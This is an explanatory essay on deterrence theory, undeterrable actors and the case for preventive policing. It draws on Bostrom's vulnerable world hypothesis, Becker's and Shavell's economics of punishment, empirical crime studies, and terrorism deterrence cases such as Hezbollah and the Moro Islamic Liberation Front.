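# Deterrence, Undeterrable Actors and the Case for Preventive Policing

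## The argument, and the terms it uses

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it seem not worth doing to anyone considering it. Criminal law does this with fines and prison, and nuclear-armed states do it with the threat of retaliation. Punishment follows only when the threat has failed, so a society that relies on punishment accepts that some harmful acts will happen. Some philosophers and security scholars doubt that a society can keep relying on deterrence if a technology lets one person or a handful kill as many people as a war does, because a few people do not care what happens to them afterwards. The remedy under debate is preventive policing, which means watching for preparations and interrupting them before the harmful act happens.

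### Easy nukes

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom begins by asking what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one.

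Secrecy would not have held for long. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left many idle physicists guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method on their own. Confiscating the materials would have come too late, since glass and batteries were already everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom imagines the state responding with on-the-spot executions for possessing the materials, paid informants and constant police raids. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

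Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught", because some people would help destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls these people the apocalyptic residual. Human character and circumstances vary so much, he reasons, that some fraction of people, though not necessarily a large one, will choose almost any act, however self-defeating. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred (the section "How many people could and would cause mass death" examines that figure). One person would struggle to carry bombs to hundreds of cities undetected, but hundreds of people could each destroy one city without cooperating.

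### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises from the story to his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade, or anything as bad or worse. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

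The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the world as it now stands. First, states cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary, with many actors pursuing money, status or comfort and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual. Anarchy here is a matter of degree, and it exists inside states as well as between them. Bostrom points out that even well-run states have not eliminated murder.

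A Type-1 vulnerability, illustrated by easy nukes, exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom doubts that this would qualify, because most cities would probably survive. A disease that killed billions would qualify even if the same team needed a year to release it, because a single success anywhere would be enough.

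Other vulnerabilities in Bostrom's typology arise from the incentives of ordinary actors, and punishment after the fact is enough to deal with some of these. He imagines, for example, a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. Dangerous emissions would still take time to build up, so the state could hold polluters to account later, and the few who escaped punishment would do little harm. With a Type-1 vulnerability, a few people could cause a catastrophe before the state could punish them.

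Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, and adds only that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe take the same position in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter retelling from 2021.

If the world did turn out to be vulnerable, Bostrom sees four ways to make it safe. Halting technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing the most dangerous lines of work could buy time. Changing people's motives also promises little against a Type-1 vulnerability. Nobody knows whether it would take one willing killer or many thousands to devastate civilisation with a future technology, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over powers of ten. Halving the number of such people then lowers the total by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty spans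 three to six powers of ten, the halving removes roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, which matches the figure he gives. The other two ways are extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. Governance between states matters for Type-1 vulnerabilities too, since one state that refused to police its own territory could expose all the others.

### Four ways to stop a burglary

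The difference between deterring people and stopping them is easier to see in an ordinary case, such as a man thinking of burgling a house.

*Deterrence by punishment* discourages a burglar by threatening him with a penalty afterwards, in this case a prison sentence. Schaub (2009), writing on strategy between states, describes the target of any deterrent threat as comparing the expected value of complying with that of defying, and the same comparison fits a calculating burglar. Suppose he expects loot worth $1,000 and a nine in ten chance of getting away from the house with it, so his expected gain is $900. (All the figures in this example are invented except the arrest ratio.) Police in the United States make about one burglary arrest for every five burglaries reported to them, according to *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration*, a National Academies review of research on prison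 and crime. If his chance of arrest is also one in five, and every arrest leads to a sentence he would pay $3,000 to avoid, his expected punishment is $600 and he goes ahead. If the sentence were long enough that he would pay $5,000 to avoid it, his expected punishment would be $1,000 and he would stay at home.

*Deterrence by denial* discourages the burglar by making him expect to fail. The householder fits a better lock, which cuts the burglar's chance of success to one half. His expected gain drops to $500, less than the original expected punishment of $600, so he again stays at home. Swan's book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of securing a car with cameras and anti-theft devices so that thieves look for an easier target.

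Now suppose the burglar is indifferent to prison. Punishment then counts for nothing in his calculation, and no sentence, however long, changes his decision. For this act, he is an *undeterrable actor*, meaning someone whom no threat of punishment that anyone can actually make would stop. The label applies only to this act because he may still respond to other threats or be unwilling to commit other crimes. The lock may not discourage him either, since an expected $500 is still better than nothing, but it physically stops half his attempts.

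*Incapacitation* removes a person's ability to do harm, whatever the person wants. A burglar in prison cannot break into houses. The criminologist Shawn Bushway, in *Incapacitation*, discusses a Dutch policy that imprisoned habitual property offenders, who had 31 previous convictions on average, for one to two years. The economist Ben Vollaard estimated that each year of prison for one such person prevented more than 50 reported crimes. He attributed this to holding chronic, drug-addicted offenders whom he considered no longer "deterrable", though he allowed that the law might also have deterred some people. Legal scholars object that choosing prisoners by their expected future offending punishes people for crimes they have not committed.

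*Preventive policing* would stop the burglar on his way to the house, with his tools in the car. This can work whatever he thinks of prison, but the police need to know that he is coming and that he is a burglar, not a locksmith. For Bostrom, the feasibility of intercepting mass killers depends on similar matters, such as how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. A burglar who expects the police to be waiting also has a reason to stay at home, so good preventive policing deters by denial as a side effect. The argument does not rely on this effect, since it concerns people who will try anyway.

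Lawyers and economists often describe measures as *ex ante* (before the harm) or *ex post* (after it). A prison sentence is both, because the state carries it out ex post but the threat of it works ex ante. Cesare Beccaria, the Enlightenment legal philosopher from whom much of modern deterrence theory descends, wrote that "It is better to prevent crimes than punish them", and he saw the prospect of certain punishment as one of the best means of prevention. People who now call for a shift from punishment to prevention use the word more narrowly, to mean prevention that does not depend on the offender's fear.

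### The argument in six premises

Most of the steps below appear in Bostrom's paper, though he does not number them or endorse all of them.

1. **Threats of punishment work only on actors who value what the threat puts at risk and who expect the punisher to reach them.** The National Academies make the second half of this a condition of deterrence in general: a sanction cannot deter, however severe, unless there is some chance of incurring it. The evidence on both conditions is in "When a threat of punishment works".

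2. **Some actors do not meet these conditions.** An attacker may expect to die, or may act in a rage or a delusion that leaves no room for weighing costs. "Who counts as undeterrable" sorts through these cases. Others may care a great deal about punishment but trust that nobody will establish who carried out the attack, and "Attackers who cannot be identified" covers this problem, which specialists call attribution. Governments have sometimes placed whole states in the same class. Their record is the subject of "States judged irrational or undeterrable".

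3. **Technology is giving some of these people the means to cause mass death.** A person or group that has such means, or can get them, is an empowered actor. Bostrom's leading worry is synthetic biology, and he notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. "How many people could and would cause mass death" looks at how far the empowered and the undeterrable overlap.

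4. **At that scale, even a few failures are intolerable.** Ordinary policing can do useful work with a modest interception rate, meaning the share of attempted attacks that it stops before they do harm. For a weapon that is destructive and easy enough, Bostrom and van der Merwe call even one person slipping past surveillance "completely unacceptable". How few failures would be too many depends on the number of attempts and the deaths each would cause, so the same section on numbers deals with this premise.

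5. **Denial and pressure on helpers cannot close the gap.** A state can try to make attacks fail, or it can threaten the attacker's enablers, the people whose goods, money, knowledge, shelter or services an attack needs. The latter approach is indirect deterrence. Bostrom favours tighter control of laboratories and suppliers as partial protection, but he argues that others will rediscover a secret method and that controls on materials fail when the materials are already everywhere. "Deterring an attack by making it likely to fail" and "Deterring suppliers, helpers and host states" take the two approaches in turn.

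6. **Preventive policing can close the gap, at an acceptable price.** Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state using today's technology to the full could deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range, and he illustrates the extreme with a High-tech Panopticon in which every citizen wears a monitoring device. "Finding an attacker before the attack" asks whether such detection can work. "The law's shift from punishing harm to preventing it" turns to preventive justice, the laws that restrict or punish people in order to avert future harm, and to what those laws cost the people they fall on.

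The conclusion is that society must shift from punishing mass killers to preventing mass killing. Bostrom stops short of this, claiming only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning a reason in favour that others may outweigh. He names some of those other reasons, including the help that such powers would give to despots, but doesn't judge the overall balance. He also has in mind only a narrow capacity, the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Anyone who wants the full conclusion therefore needs a separate argument for the words "at an acceptable price".

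The argument also works by ruling out alternatives, so it depends on having a complete list of them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would add two. One is to chart possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. The other is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by resisting the totalitarian movements that he believes help create it. "Whether weak deterrence justifies preventive policing" assesses the objections to the inference, and "What the argument establishes" returns to the conclusion.

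## When a threat of punishment works

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, gave the standard account of when a threat deters. Becker thought that a useful theory of crime could do without special theories of psychological inadequacy or inherited traits and simply apply the analysis that economists use for other choices. His model generalises the burglar's sums in the previous section. Let *g* be the gain, *p* the probability of punishment, and *f* how bad the punishment would feel to that person, in the same units as the gain. The threat deters when

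*p* × *f* > *g*

The state affects *p* through what it spends on police and courts, and *f* through the size and form of the penalty.

The burglar counted in dollars, but the same calculation works in any unit. Suppose a crime is worth ten years of freedom to a man, and the penalty is 30 years in prison. If he has a 50 per cent chance of going to prison, his expected punishment is 15 years, which is more than ten, so he doesn't commit the crime. If the chance falls to 30 per cent, his expected punishment is nine years, so he commits it. The threat stops working when the chance drops below one in three.

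A second man would gain just as much, but the worst available sentence feels to him like losing only two years, perhaps because he expects to die soon. Even if he were certain to go to prison, he would lose only two years for a gain worth ten. The probability of punishment would have to be greater than five to deter him, and no probability can be greater than one.

The inequality depends on how the offender sees each quantity. The gain can include revenge, fame or the satisfaction of a religious duty, and the probability is his own estimate, which may be far from the true one.

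If only the product of the probability of punishment (*p*) and its severity (*f*) matters, the state can trade one for the other. A 20 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine and a 40 per cent chance of a $500 fine both have an expected cost of $200. Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, explains that a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, treats the two alike, while a risk-averse person is deterred more by the larger fine. Catching offenders is expensive and fining them is cheap, so Becker stressed the advantage of catching few and punishing them heavily. Jeremy Bentham had argued in 1789 that penalties should increase as the chance of catching offenders falls.

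### Certainty and severity

Research on actual offenders gives little support to the idea that certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much more consistent evidence that certainty deters crime than that severity does. Nagin attributed most of the effect of certainty to the chance of arrest, not to what the courts do afterwards. The National Academies review of prison and crime likewise concluded that lengthening already long sentences has a modest deterrent effect at best.

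In Florida, as in most American states, courts treat offenders as adults from the day they turn 18, which makes their sentences much longer. If longer sentences deterred strongly, offending should drop sharply on that day. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, David Lee and Justin McCrary (2017) found a fall of only about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from no change.

Very long sentences can have a larger effect. California's "three strikes" law set a sentence of 25 years to life for a third qualifying conviction. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people who had stood trial for two qualifying offences but were convicted of only one. Felony arrests were 17 to 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes. Many people with two strikes still offended, though most of them faced 25 years to life.

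The certainty of punishment often has a larger effect than its severity. After the bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the police posted guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, 2004) found that blocks with guards had about 75 per cent fewer car thefts than the rest of the same neighbourhoods, and that the effect disappeared within a block or two. It's hard to say how much of this was fear of punishment, because a policeman standing beside a car also makes the theft likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial.

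A Danish study separates the two better, because a DNA record makes an offender easier to identify after a crime but does not make the crime harder to commit. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) studied a large expansion of Denmark's database. Adding offenders to it reduced their reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the probability of detection cuts crime by more than 2 per cent.

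One likely reason for the difference is that people care less about the distant future. To someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, ten years in prison feels like about 6.1 years today, and 20 years feels like about 8.5. Doubling the sentence therefore raises its felt severity by only 39 per cent, while doubling the chance of prison doubles the expected punishment. Becker's inequality still holds as long as *f* stands for the severity the offender feels, not the length of the sentence.

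Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary crime, so it doesn't directly measure how would-be mass killers respond. It does suggest that harsher sentences would be a poor way to strengthen a weak threat, especially against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

### The ceiling on penalties

Even if severity worked as well as certainty, it would have a limit, which is clearest with money: people can't lose more than they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses at most $30,000, so the larger liability deters him no more than a $30,000 one would. In one of the paper's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant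 only because its own losses can't exceed $100 million.

The ceiling also affects how careful people are. In Shavell's model, care costs *x* and reduces the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident causes a loss of *L*, so society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any harm he causes, but whose assets *y* are less than *L*, instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. He therefore takes too little care, and if his assets are small enough he takes none.

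Insurance does not solve this by itself. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000 of liability, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would not otherwise bear, so he may rationally decline to buy it. The state can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured person has no reason to take care.

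A fine can't fully deter someone who is unable to pay it, so criminal law also threatens other penalties. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that prison is useful where the fine needed to deter would exceed a person's assets. But prison costs society far more than a fine, which only moves money from one person to another. Prisons need buildings and guards, and prisoners lose years of work and freedom. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, concludes that a good system would rarely impose such penalties, because the threat of them would deter most crimes.

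Prison sentences are limited too, since nobody can serve more than a lifetime. In an example from Shavell's book chapters, a person would gain 200 from an act that does harm of 1,000, but the worst possible punishment is equivalent to a loss of only 100 for him, so no threat can deter him. Shavell concludes that the state should not punish him, because punishment would cost something and deter nobody. This holds only under his assumptions that the state knows exactly who cannot be deterred and that punishment has no purpose except to deter.

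Real states don't know this, and another of his examples is closer to their position. Suppose the worst penalty is equivalent to a loss of 50, and the act does harm of 100. Some people would gain 40 from the act and others 70, and the state cannot tell them apart. A threat of 40 or more stops the first group, while the second group acts anyway and the state has to bear the cost of punishing them. The threat may still be well worth making, so the presence of some undeterrable people is not a reason to give up on deterring the rest.

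Even the largest possible penalty deters less when it is unlikely to be imposed. Shavell describes a firm with assets of $100,000 that could prevent $25,000 of pollution damage by spending $10,000. Because pollution is hard to trace, the firm has only a 5 per cent chance of facing a penalty. Its expected loss can never exceed 5 per cent of $100,000, or $5,000, which is less than it would spend on prevention, so it pollutes. For the expected fine to equal the harm, the fine would have to be $500,000, which the firm doesn't have. If *p* is the probability of punishment and *m* is the worst penalty that the state can impose, the strongest possible threat is *p* × *m*, and it can't deter anyone who stands to gain more than that.

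### Marginal deterrence

A ceiling on penalties can also remove what economists call marginal deterrence, the threat of extra punishment that discourages someone from committing a worse crime instead of a lesser one. If a kidnapper faces the same sentence whether or not he kills his hostage, the law gives him no added reason to spare the hostage, and he might kill to avoid leaving a witness.

Once an act is serious enough to receive the worst penalty, the law cannot punish a worse act more severely. Suppose that life imprisonment is the worst penalty, that it feels like losing 40 years, and that the courts impose it for a single murder. Someone who kills a million people faces the same 40 years, or about 21 minutes per death.

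A legislature could keep some marginal deterrence by saving the worst penalty for the worst crimes. It might, for instance, set ten years for one death and add five for each tenfold increase in deaths, reaching 40 years at a million. But a single murder would carry only ten years, and a killer who went from 100,000 victims to a million would risk only five more. The police can help by searching harder for someone who has killed more people. If that raises the chance of punishment for a million deaths from 60 to 95 per cent, the expected punishment rises from 24 years to 38, though even certain punishment would raise it only to 40.

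The gain has no such ceiling for an attacker who wants as many deaths as possible. Suppose he values each death at a thousandth of a year of his own freedom, and an attack would certainly put him in prison for the remaining 40 years of his life. Killing 10,000 people would be worth ten years to him, so the threat stops him. Killing 100,000 would be worth 100 years, so the same threat fails. The only difference is his weapon, which means a technology that allows larger attacks could make some people undeterrable who could be deterred before. This makes it harder to count such people from the record of smaller crimes.

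### A rate and a guarantee

Becker's inequality describes one person, but a state makes its threats to a whole population, whose members have different gains and fears. Shavell represents this with a distribution of gains. If *F*(*s*) is the share of people whose gain from a harmful act is less than *s*, then an expected punishment of *s* deters that share and leaves 1 − *F*(*s*) undeterred. Even the largest possible expected punishment, *p* × *m*, leaves 1 − *F*(*p* × *m*) undeterred. Deterrence therefore reduces the number of people who commit the act, and that number reaches zero only if nobody's gain is above *p* × *m*.

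For most crimes, a society only wants to keep the rate tolerable. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on Becker's essay, explains Becker's view that there is an optimal amount of crime, because both crime and fighting it are costly. Beyond some point, another police officer costs more than the crimes he would prevent. Shavell reaches the same result and adds that optimal enforcement will tend to fall short of perfect deterrence, perhaps far short. A society can therefore reasonably tolerate some shoplifting.

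The reasoning changes when one failure could kill a very large number of people. Suppose a million people have the means to cause mass death and deterrence works on 99.9 per cent of them. That would be an extraordinary success by the standards of criminal justice, but 1,000 people would still be undeterred. If a new policy cut that number by 42 per cent, the largest effect in the Danish DNA study, 580 would remain.

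The more people a threat must deter, the more reliably it must deter each of them. If nine independent actors each comply with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one does not is only 0.9 per cent. With a million actors, it is almost certain that at least one does not. For a 99 per cent chance that all million comply, each would have to be 99.999999 per cent reliable. A threat that is good enough for a handful of nuclear-armed states might therefore be inadequate for a large population with similar power. The calculation overstates the danger because it assumes that everyone who is not deterred makes an attempt, while most people have no wish to commit mass murder even if nobody would punish them.

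### Before the act, at the act or after the harm

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention, and who intervenes. His *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) develops the scheme and distinguishes three stages. The state can intervene before an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir to prevent pollution or refusing a licence to a nuclear plant. It can penalise a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, such as shooting at someone and missing, or running a hotel without sprinklers. Or it can wait until someone has suffered harm, as courts do in most accident cases.

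The choice between acting early and punishing after harm depends first on who knows more about the danger. If the state knows little about how risky an act is, it does better to wait, because actual harm is evidence of risk. If it can't tell whether a man carrying a gun will ever threaten anyone with it, it may be best to let people carry guns and punish only those who brandish them. When the state knows more than the people involved, it does better to act early. Shavell's example is an insecticide that the state, but not the user, knows to cause cancer. Warning the user might be enough, if the state can reach him.

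The second consideration is whether the state can catch offenders and threaten them with enough to deter them. If it can't, prevention becomes more attractive. Punishing the dangerous act, whether or not it causes harm, is a middle course between prevention and punishing harm, and it can work with much smaller penalties. Suppose an act has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000 and benefits the person who commits it by 50. If he pays only when harm occurs, he needs assets of at least 500 before the threat can stop him, since 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If he is certain to face a penalty for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. This advantage shrinks as harm becomes more likely. For an attack that is almost sure to succeed, a penalty for the final act has to be nearly as large as one for the harm, so the law has to target earlier steps, such as acquiring the materials. Shavell allows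 for this, noting that stopping one act, such as shooting, may depend on an earlier one, such as brandishing the gun.

The third consideration is cost. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than officers watching for polluters, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive. Waiting for harm saves a great deal of work, because most dangerous behaviour causes no accident. Dangerous acts now lead to accident claims only when they cause harm, and Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all such acts.

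Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares letting victims sue after an accident with setting safety rules beforehand. The choice depends on what the state and private parties each know, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and administrative costs. Regulation has the advantage where the harm could exceed what the responsible party owns, or where victims couldn't trace it to its source. Liability has the advantage where the parties understand the risks better than a regulator does, and it usually costs less to run because most risky behaviour never leads to a claim. Shavell's work on judgment-proof parties suggests that a combination of policies would be best, since each has weaknesses.

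Sanctions do little to stop an undeterrable person planning a mass killing, which favours acting as early as possible. But the state usually doesn't know what the attacker intends until late in the preparations, if at all, and this favours acting later. Shavell makes the same point about breach of contract, which the state rarely knows about in advance. The cost of prevention depends on how many innocent people the state would have to watch to find one attacker.

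Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, argues that incapacitating people is often worthwhile even when threats could have deterred them. Deterrence may need a fairly high probability of punishment, which is expensive, while imprisoning offenders can bring benefits even if the police catch few of them. His model covers several periods, and the benefit comes from preventing crimes that prisoners would otherwise have committed later. Incapacitation can therefore work against a habitual burglar, but it doesn't help against someone whose first serious crime is also his last unless the state detains him before he commits it.

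Safety regulators face a milder version of the information problem. Shavell observes that they tend to regulate what is easy to judge and check, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and to leave alone details like how much wood it keeps in the basement. Similarly, a state that can't tell what people intend may still be able to control particular materials and equipment, if few people need them for legitimate purposes.

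## Who counts as undeterrable

No threat deters a person who stands to gain more than *p* × *m*, the largest expected punishment a state can threaten. Some of these people are calm and sane, and many of the mad, fanatical or suicidal people who are ordinarily called undeterrable do respond to threats.

### An actor, an act and a threat

Whether someone is undeterrable depends on the action to be deterred and the threat used to deter it. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva describe how Israel bombarded Lebanon in 1996 in an operation meant to break the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. Hundreds of rockets went on landing in northern Israel, and Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. But that year it agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel in return for an Israeli promise not to attack Lebanese civilians, and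 the agreement largely held for a decade. The same Israeli threats that failed to stop Hezbollah from fighting in southern Lebanon helped to stop its attacks inside Israel.

The agreement broke down in July 2006, when Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid and a month of war followed. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known how Israel would respond. Deterrence failed because he misjudged the threat. An undeterrable actor would have ordered the raid even knowing the consequences.

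Who counts as undeterrable also depends on which threats a state is willing to make. Trager and Zagorcheva mention that a state could threaten terrorists' families or communities, but they don't pursue the idea because it would probably win the terrorists more support. A state that refuses, out of decency, to threaten a man's children will find more people undeterrable than a state that is willing to, and most societies want to keep that refusal.

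Becker's inequality, *p* × *f* > *g*, also assumes that nothing bad happens to a person who obeys. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, a paper on applying deterrence to terrorists, questions this. Some actors see holding back as a loss, and some expect punishment even if they comply. Let *c* be the cost of holding back and *q* the probability of punishment for someone who holds back. The threat then deters when

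(*p* − *q*) × *f* > *g* + *c*

The man in the previous section valued a crime at ten years of freedom and obeyed because he faced a 50 per cent chance of 30 years in prison. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the state will imprison him for 30 years even if he obeys, obeying reduces his expected punishment by only nine years, from 15 to six, and he commits the crime. He also commits it if he is sure of being left alone but would lose the equivalent of six years by doing nothing, because the crime is then worth 16 years to him and his expected punishment is 15. Wilner gives the example of al-Qaeda, whose leaders had little reason to believe that giving up terrorism would end the hunt for them, because the United States had vowed to crush the group. A state can therefore make people undeterrable by promising to punish them whatever they do.

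### Irrational, driven, impulsive or ready to die

None of these descriptions means the same as "undeterrable". A person can reason badly about most things and still be afraid of prison. Robert Jervis wrote in 1979 that deterrence needs "much less than full rationality", and Trager and Zagorcheva rely on this point. The person only has to give some weight to costs and benefits. The dying man in the previous section reasoned perfectly well, but no threat could deter him because even the worst sentence felt like a loss of two years.

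Strong motivation raises *g*, but it also gives a punisher something to threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva define a terrorist's motivation as how much he values his political goals compared with things like life, liberty and property. On this definition, a highly motivated person cares little about prison and a great deal about anything that would set back his cause.

An impulsive person does not weigh the threat of punishment, at least while the impulse lasts. This explains many fights and some murders, but it rarely explains an attack that takes weeks to prepare. An FBI study of 63 active shooters in the United States (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) found that most of those whose planning time it could establish had planned for a week or longer. Someone who prepares for that long has many chances to think about the consequences. If a weapon were ready to use at once, a person could attack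 on impulse, without that time to reconsider.

Someone willing to die may still be deterrable, although this willingness is the quality people most often treat as proof otherwise. It makes a death sentence useless, but soldiers risk death and still obey orders for fear of disgrace, and a person who would die for a cause usually wants the death to achieve something. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that people who would give their lives for a certain success may be unwilling to begin a plan that will probably fail. Making the attack less likely to succeed could therefore stop some of them when no punishment would.

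### How a threat loses its hold

Some people are *indifferent to loss*. A person in deep despair may value nothing that a court can take away, so *f* is close to zero. This indifference may be temporary or partial. Someone who doesn't care about prison may still care what happens to a parent or a child.

Others are *expecting death*, so punishment matters to them only if they survive. Suppose an attacker thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of dying in the attack and, if he survives, a 95 per cent chance of spending his remaining 40 years in prison. His expected punishment is 3.8 years (10 per cent of 95 per cent of 40), a tenth of what it would be if he was certain to survive. He may also be able to kill himself when the police arrive. If suicide seems as bad to him as losing five years, no sentence can seem worse than that, however long it is, because he can choose suicide instead.

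Some people *welcome retaliation*. For them *f* is negative, so a more credible threat makes the attack more attractive. Wilner suggests that al-Qaeda may have wanted more Western military intervention to hasten the upheaval it hoped for. Trager and Zagorcheva cite research finding that extremist Palestinian attacks on Israelis often came when peace seemed closest. One reading is that the attackers wanted to provoke Israel into hitting back, which would win moderates to their side. A government facing such an enemy does better to limit its response than to promise a harsh one.

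The remaining group is *deluded about the consequences*. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a long zoning dispute with his town, drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another for more than two hours and then shot himself. *Agential Risks* (Torres 2016), a study of who might use a world-destroying technology, quotes his belief that God had asked him to do it. Someone who believes this expects a penalty for holding back (the *c* in the inequality) that is worse than any a court can impose.

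Delusion is different from an ordinary mistake. Osama bin Laden pointed to American withdrawals from Beirut in 1983 and Somalia in 1993 as signs of weakness, and he seems to have expected a limited response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Abu al-Walid al-Masri, an al-Qaeda strategist, later condemned him for misjudging American power and losing the Taliban state that sheltered them. A clearer threat might have changed some minds in al-Qaeda, but it would not have changed Heemeyer's.

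### The case against deterring terrorists

After the 2001 attacks, the US National Security Strategy said that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva identify three arguments for this view: that terrorists are irrational, that they are too motivated to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" at which a state could strike back.

They answer the charge that terrorists are irrational by looking at groups. Terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose the means that serve them best, even if some members do not. The groups also set doctrine aside when it serves their interests. Al-Qaeda, for example, was willing to work with Iraq's secular Baathists against the United States.

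Motivation is the harder problem. Trager and Zagorcheva classify groups by how motivated they are and by whether the state could accept any of their goals.

| | The state could accept some of the group's goals | The two sides want exactly opposite things |
|---|---|---|
| **Less motivated** | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| **Highly motivated** | Threaten the group's political goals | No lasting deterrence by punishment |

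Even a fanatical network has members in the top row. An attack needs financiers, suppliers and organisers as well as an attacker, and the financiers often have more to lose. Plotters are also easier to deter early. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plotter would give up 30 years of freedom for a successful attack. When he starts, he gives it a 10 per cent chance of success, so the plan is worth three years to him. On the last day the chance is 90 per cent and the plan is worth 27 years. An expected punishment of five years would stop him at the start but not at the end. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want states to attach penalties to early steps, although these are the hardest to detect.

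For highly motivated groups, they propose threatening the group's cause. Most groups on the US list of terrorist organisations care chiefly about a local conflict in which the United States has little at stake. The United States can offer to stay out of that conflict if the group keeps away from more dangerous organisations, and threaten to intervene against the group if it does not.

Their test case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. In 2000 the Philippine army launched an all-out offensive and overran the group's main base, Camp Abubakar, but the MILF fought on. According to intelligence sources, the group had also opened the camp to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. After September 2001 the United States threatened to put the MILF on its terrorist list, which would restrict its fund-raising abroad, and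 to withdraw $30 million that Congress had set aside for the MILF's region. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its South-East Asian ally Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence for strikes on kidnapping gangs, including information about its own former members.

The governments had tried force alone on a smaller group nearby, Abu Sayyaf. From January to July 2002, an operation involving about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, two of the three hostages the troops had come to free died, and the group moved to another island and continued bombing.

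The MILF is a good test in that it had helped al-Qaeda before, so there was something to deter it from. But it is a single case, and the peace talks had begun before 2001, so Trager and Zagorcheva admit they can only speculate about how much American threats affected the talks. The MILF's cooperation was also imperfect. In 2015 Philippine police killed a wanted Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker in an area where the MILF operated, and 44 officers died in fighting with MILF members and a splinter group. Still, the MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014 and went on to govern an autonomous region, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no threat or offer could influence it.

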